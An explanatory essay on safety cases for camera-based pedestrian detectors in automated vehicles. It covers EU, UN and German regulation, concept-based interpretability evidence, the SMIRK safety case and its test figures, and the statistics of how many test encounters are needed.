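In the EU, Regulation 2018/858 sets the general framework for type approval, and Regulation 2019/2144 lists the safety systems a vehicle needs. Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists became mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026. The EU test is more lenient than the US test, which manufacturers don't yet have to meet.

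### When the car drives itself

Emergency braking assists a driver, who must still watch the road. The rules for automated driving require more, because if the system misses a pedestrian, nothing else may protect them. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and drive it without constant supervision. Its first version limited these systems to 60 km/h and required the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crossed in clear view at up to 5 km/h. This requirement applies even though the systems may be used only on roads where pedestrians are prohibited.

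The regulation combines such tests with an audit, in which the manufacturer must explain its safety concept and show how it dealt with faults and with situations the system might not handle. An auditor could ask about dusk, for example. The manufacturer might include results from concept-based analysis in its answer, but it may rely on test statistics or a second sensor instead.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 follows the same pattern for vehicles that can drive without a human driver. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety management and documentation, carry out tests and require reports once the vehicles are in use. The UN has prepared a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which also relies on a safety case and an audit. Its adoption is planned for June 2026.

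The EU AI Act of 2024 doesn't itself require a manufacturer to explain the features of its pedestrian detector. Article 2 exempts products covered by the type-approval regulations from most of the Act's direct obligations. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include transparency, accuracy and robustness, into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. A future vehicle rule could therefore require some form of interpretability. However, the Act's transparency requirement is that the people using a system can interpret its output and use it correctly, and a confidence score and a good manual might satisfy that without any analysis of the latent space.

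National law determines where driverless vehicles may operate. A German law of July 2021 allows them in approved areas. The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants a permit for the vehicle, the responsible state authority approves the area, and a human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely. A 2022 ordinance specifies the technical requirements and the documents to submit.

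The German law also forbids the system from weighing human lives by personal characteristics such as age when the vehicle can't avoid endangering someone. This rule applies to the choice between people the vehicle has detected. If a detector misses children more often than adults, as all those tested by Li and colleagues did, children face a greater risk before the system has any choice to make. The authorities would have to find this weakness in the manufacturer's safety documentation or in tests that report results for children separately.

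## What can concept evidence add to a safety case?

A safety case consists of claims about a system, the reasoning that connects them, and evidence such as test results and reviews. Engineers often draw it as a tree in goal structuring notation. The goal at the top is the claim they want to establish. Strategies explain how they divide a goal into smaller ones, and each branch ends in evidence. Engineers also state the context, such as the roads and weather for which a claim holds.

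*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) found that automated driving lacks explicit requirements for building safety-case arguments, and proposes a general structure for them. The product argument is about the vehicle, the process argument is about how the company developed it, and the conformance argument covers standards and laws. Two further arguments justify the context and the soundness of the reasoning. Most concept results would belong in the product argument. Checks such as swapped backgrounds and control vectors would fit the soundness argument, because they help establish whether a "leg" result is really about legs.

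### One branch in words

"Clearly visible pedestrians in the vehicle's path are detected" is too vague for a safety case, since an assessor couldn't tell which result would refute it. A usable version might look like this:

- Goal: in daylight and at up to 30 km/h, the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 clearly visible pedestrians who are in the vehicle's path and within 24 metres.
- Strategy: show that each known type of network error is under control.
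  - Subgoal: the detector finds such people on streets it was not trained on. Evidence: the number of misses in a representative test, and an inspection of the labels.
  - Subgoal: it still finds them after small changes to the image. Evidence: tests with noise, blur and different brightness.
  - Subgoal: it recognises people by their bodies rather than by the pavement. Evidence: concept masks on new backgrounds, and experiments that replace body-part features.

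The last subgoal supports the main goal only indirectly. A detector could rely on people's bodies and still miss too many people, or rely on the pavement and rarely miss anyone on ordinary streets. Meeting the subgoal makes the test results more believable for streets outside the test. The safety case would hardly need it if nobody doubted that the test covered every relevant street.

### Concepts as places to split a network

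Schwalbe and Schels published a template with a similar division in 2020. In it, the claim about the network's internal structure is that the network uses the essential concepts and combines them sensibly. Engineers could support the first part with concept analysis, heatmaps or visualised features. For the second, they could extract rules from the network and read them, or check their own rules with the solvers mentioned earlier.

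Schwalbe and Schels wanted numbers for this branch because they found few quantitative methods for judging internal representations. An engineer can't easily set a pass mark for a heatmap, even if the highlighting on a pedestrian's legs looks convincing. A concept model's IoU can have a pass mark, but the score depends on how the concept model is trained, as with Net2Vec. For their traffic-sign classifier, the set IoU for the digit 3 was 0.473 when they pretrained the concept model on a balanced set of image sections and 0.094 when they didn't, with the same loss and classifier. A safety case that required a set IoU of 0.4 would therefore also have to specify how to train the concept model.

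They propose splitting the network into modules because they expect the effort of arguing safety to grow exponentially with the network's size. Engineers would find the layers that represent known concepts, delete connections with small weights, and cut the network where the outputs have a clear meaning. They would then retrain the parts if necessary.

In a pedestrian detector, the first module might turn an image into maps of heads, torsos, arms and legs, and the second might turn those maps into bounding boxes around pedestrians. Engineers could test the first module on images with labelled body parts. They could give the second module artificial maps showing two legs but no head, and check whether it still returns a box.

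The difficulty is deciding what to pass between the modules, because a layer with 256 features carries much more information than four body-part scores. If the second module receives only the four scores, it loses everything else the detector used, and probably some accuracy. If it receives all 256 features, most of its input still doesn't correspond to a named concept. Deleting connections and retraining would also mean repeating the earlier tests.

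### Evidence for everyday knowledge

Schwalbe developed the template further in her 2022 dissertation and added a catalogue of methods for producing evidence, sorted by development stage and purpose. Some methods improve the network, others prove that it has a property, and others reduce the remaining risk elsewhere in the vehicle.

Some of the safety requirements in Schwalbe's argument come from everyday knowledge, such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". A pedestrian detector doesn't output eyes, so she uses concept models to check such rules. The comparisons of concept vectors and the body-part monitor described earlier both belong to this part of her argument.

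Schwalbe also uses concept models to build proxy models, sets of readable rules that imitate the network's output. For example, a rule might classify an image section as showing a person if it contains an eye above a torso. Schwalbe reports that the proxies agree closely with the original networks, but close agreement doesn't show that a proxy reproduces rare errors. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians and its proxy agrees with it on 99 per cent of all pedestrians. The two would disagree on about 100 of every 10,000 pedestrians, and the one the detector misses could be among them.

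Schwalbe concludes that the evidence still has gaps and that a convincing safety argument for such networks will require more research.

### Tracing parts of a detector to requirements

In 2021, Feifel and colleagues applied the tracing of requirements from the aviation standard DO-178C to their prototype-based detector. They began with the high-level requirement that the detector's latent space must be interpretable, and derived six low-level requirements:

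1. The latent space has an explicit structure.
2. Its feature vectors describe the centres of pedestrians.
3. Confidence scores come from interpretable reasoning.
4. The threshold for accepting a detection comes from statistics on the training images.
5. The detector combines the results of several prototypes linearly.
6. The size of a box comes from the same latent space.

They then identified the learned parts that fulfil these requirements and called them "DNN artifacts". These are the prototypes, the layer that normalises the distances, the layer that weights them, and the layer that predicts a person's height. A table links each artifact and relevant piece of code to the requirements it serves.

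This is more traceability than an ordinary detector offers. If the confidence scores are wrong, an engineer can examine the few weights that combine the four distances. But the prototypes are linked to all six requirements, so a fault in them could violate any of the six, and the table wouldn't show which. The artifacts also contain only about 1,300 learned numbers, including four prototypes of 256 numbers each, while the feature extractor has more than 20 million. Feifel and colleagues leave the feature extractor out and acknowledge that it remains uninterpretable.

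The six requirements also describe how the detector works, not how well it performs. A detector could meet all of them and still miss a child in front of the car. Feifel and colleagues write that a conclusive argument needs measurable evidence from tests based on the requirements, which they left for future work.

Feifel's dissertation supplies some of these measurements. One goal in its safety argument concerns the risk of missing nearby, clearly visible pedestrians, and his filtered miss rates support it. Other goals cover interpretability and the step from synthetic to real images. He lists robustness, uncertainty and the remaining detection errors as open issues.

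### A complete safety case without concepts

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a full safety case for the neural network in SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its radar first checks for an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLOv5 detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects image sections that look unlike the training data. SMIRK brakes only if a detection passes all three checks.

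The safety case covers only easy conditions: a straight rural road, clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, always upright, with no other traffic. It still needs 34 documents and datasets, ranging from the requirements and the training data to a log of known errors. These items are prescribed by AMLAS, a University of York procedure that Borg and colleagues followed. They formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, and engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on separate images.

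None of the 34 items in SMIRK's safety case analyses what the detector's features represent. Borg and colleagues write that SMIRK's networks "do not actively explain their outputs". They tried to make the case understandable to an assessor through simple metrics and careful documentation.

The table shows three of the results on the separate test images.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
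|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives. The anomaly detector solved that problem but rejected real pedestrians as well, so the number of misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. (A miss here means that there was no box at all. SMIRK's evaluation counts a badly placed box only as a false positive.)

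The last row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. The written requirement allows up to 1 per cent of sequences to have more than one miss, but the evaluation allows 3 per cent. The complete system meets the 3 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit.

The published counts also reveal a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. The test images show three computer-generated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. If the three people appear equally often within 50 metres, he is within that range in roughly 30,700 images. The system missed him in about 2,600 of these, or 8.5 per cent. That exceeds the limit of 7 per cent, although the overall miss rate of 3.2 per cent meets it. The training images contained no construction worker, so the detector may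 have treated his clothes as anomalous.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25, but two still ended in a collision because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. SMIRK did not brake in any of 13 further scenarios with cubes, cones and other shapes.

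### KI Absicherung and use in industry

SMIRK's safety case covers a demonstrator. The KI Absicherung project was more ambitious. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes its aim as a "stringent and provable safety argumentation" for AI in highly automated driving. Two earlier German projects on testing such vehicles had not examined learned networks in detail. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) cites two collections of KI Absicherung's final results, one on methods for assuring AI and one on the assurance strategy.

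The project funded research on concepts, including the 2021 prototype-based detector and some of Schwalbe's work, but this doesn't show how much weight its final argument gave them. Even after the project, Feifel writes in his 2025 dissertation that automated driving has no conclusive and widely accepted safety argument.

The proposals have close links to industry. Schwalbe and Schels worked at Continental, and Feifel and his co-author Bonarens at Stellantis, which owns Opel. Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2021 paper reports that a company used its method to release a vehicle or that an authority accepted it as evidence. But published papers may reveal little about what companies do internally. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

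### How many encounters a test needs

The example goal above allows fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 encounters. To support it by testing alone, engineers need enough encounters without a miss to make a worse detector implausible. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, this has to be at most 0.05 at the limit:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

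About 30,000 encounters without a miss are enough. One miss raises the requirement to about 47,400 encounters, and two misses raise it to about 63,000.

A good detector can easily fail such a test. One that misses 1 in 20,000 people is twice as good as required, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. Even a detector that misses 1 in 100,000 would fail about a quarter of the time.

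The encounters also have to be independent, and successive camera images are not. A common approximation for the number of independent observations is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of images per encounter and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 images per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, 30,000 images are worth about 594 independent ones. Without a single miss, they would show only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 200.

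SMIRK's test set, for example, has 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they come from 1,848 scenarios with the same three figures. Even if the scenarios were independent and the detector had found the pedestrian in all of them, the result would support an upper limit of only about 1 miss in 600 scenarios.

Testing also provides weaker evidence about rare groups. If 1 per cent of encounters involve a child in the dark, a test of 30,000 encounters includes 300 of these. Even if the detector missed none of them, engineers could claim only that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of such children.

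### What concept results could change

Concept evidence could help most by telling engineers where to look. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of people in one unusual group, such as people in long coats at dusk, and 1 in 20,000 of everyone else. If the group accounts for 1 per cent of encounters, the overall miss rate is

0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.00025

or 1 in 4,000, which is worse than the limit. Random encounters would reveal a miss with 95 per cent probability only after about 12,000. If concept analysis had already shown that the detector barely registers legs under long coats, engineers could test that group directly, and about 150 encounters would be enough for the same probability.

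These 150 encounters can disprove the safety claim but can't replace the 30,000. Engineers chose them because they expected failures, so the miss rate among them doesn't describe ordinary traffic. To include these encounters in an overall estimate, engineers must know each group's share of real encounters and weight the group by it.

To replace part of the large test, engineers would have to convert a concept score into a number of encounters. A Bayesian calculation allows this in principle. If they could justify treating good concept results as equivalent to 10,000 earlier encounters without a miss, they would need only about 20,000 new ones. But the three proposals don't link concept scores to failure rates, so they give no basis for choosing 10,000 rather than 10. In Feifel's experiments, the miss rate didn't consistently fall when cluster quality and mask scores improved.

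Such a link could exist. To test for it, researchers could train, say, 20 detectors with different data and settings, measure their concept scores, and count their misses on streets from another country. With 20 detectors, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.44 to be statistically significant. The concept scores would also have to predict these misses better than the miss rate on familiar streets does, because that rate is already available. Until someone has done this, a high concept score shouldn't reduce the number of test encounters, though a low score can still be a good reason to investigate.

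### Assumptions about bodies

A rule such as "a person has a head, arms and legs" describes a typical view of a typical adult. It is less accurate for someone in a wheelchair, a person with an amputated leg, or a parent whose body is mostly hidden behind a pram. If the safety case treats agreement with the rule as good behaviour, engineers may improve the detector for typical bodies and overlook everyone else.

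The danger depends on how engineers use the rule. If the rule only raises an alarm when it finds a leg without a box, an unusual body at worst fails to trigger the alarm, and the detector's output stays the same. Feifel's concept-based detector deletes boxes that contain no recognised body part, so it could discard a correct detection of someone whose limbs it doesn't recognise. A safety case for such a detector would need separate counts of missed people with unusual outlines, with and without the rule.

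Behavioural tests contain assumptions too. SMIRK's requirements exclude people sitting or lying on the road, and every child in its simulator is a boy. Written rules at least let an assessor see such assumptions and object to them.

### Other sensors and tracking

A vehicle may still avoid a pedestrian that its camera network misses. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each independently miss 1 per cent of encounters. A car that brakes when either detects a person misses 1 in 10,000 encounters, while one that brakes only when both do misses nearly 2 per cent. SMIRK works the second way, so its camera can only prevent braking that the radar would otherwise trigger.

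The assumption of independence is also optimistic. If the laser scanner misses 10 per cent of the people whom the camera misses, the first arrangement fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters instead of 1 in 10,000. Tracking also changes the calculation, because the vehicle keeps track of a person who goes undetected in one image in ten but may lose someone who goes undetected for two seconds.

Feifel excludes other sensors and tracking to keep the problem manageable, though he considers them probably necessary for automated driving. The cases he prioritizes, such as nearby people in full view, may therefore not be the ones where a camera miss remains dangerous in a complete vehicle. Engineers should first identify the camera's misses that the other sensors don't cover, then examine the concepts involved in those. For example, if the laser scanner often misses people in dark clothing that absorbs its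 light, it would be most useful to know whether the camera network still registers their heads and legs.

### Could behavioural tests be enough?

A simple system may not need concept evidence. Borg and colleagues consider their evidence sufficient for SMIRK's narrow conditions, although it includes no concept analysis. In the construction worker example, engineers could find the problem from the network's outputs alone, by sorting the misses by person.

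Engineers can also test many suspicions about concepts without examining the network's internals, by changing images and directly measuring how many people the detector misses. Changing a coat's colour, as in the earlier example, is one such test. They can also paste the same pedestrian onto a field and a road to see whether the detector relies on the pavement, or cover the legs to see whether detection depends on them.

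Concept analysis has an advantage when nobody has thought of the right external test, or when the detector still works but only barely. At a threshold of 0.5, pedestrians with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as found. The score reveals the first pedestrian's narrow margin, and the features may show that the detector barely responded to that person's body and relied on the kerb. Retraining concept models after a detector update also costs much less than collecting 30,000 new encounters.

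An experiment could test whether this advantage is real. Two teams would get the same detector and the same amount of time, but only one would see the concept results. Each team would predict situations in which the detector fails, and an independent group would test the predictions on new images. If the team with concept results correctly predicted more kinds of failure, a manufacturer would have a good reason to pay for the analysis.
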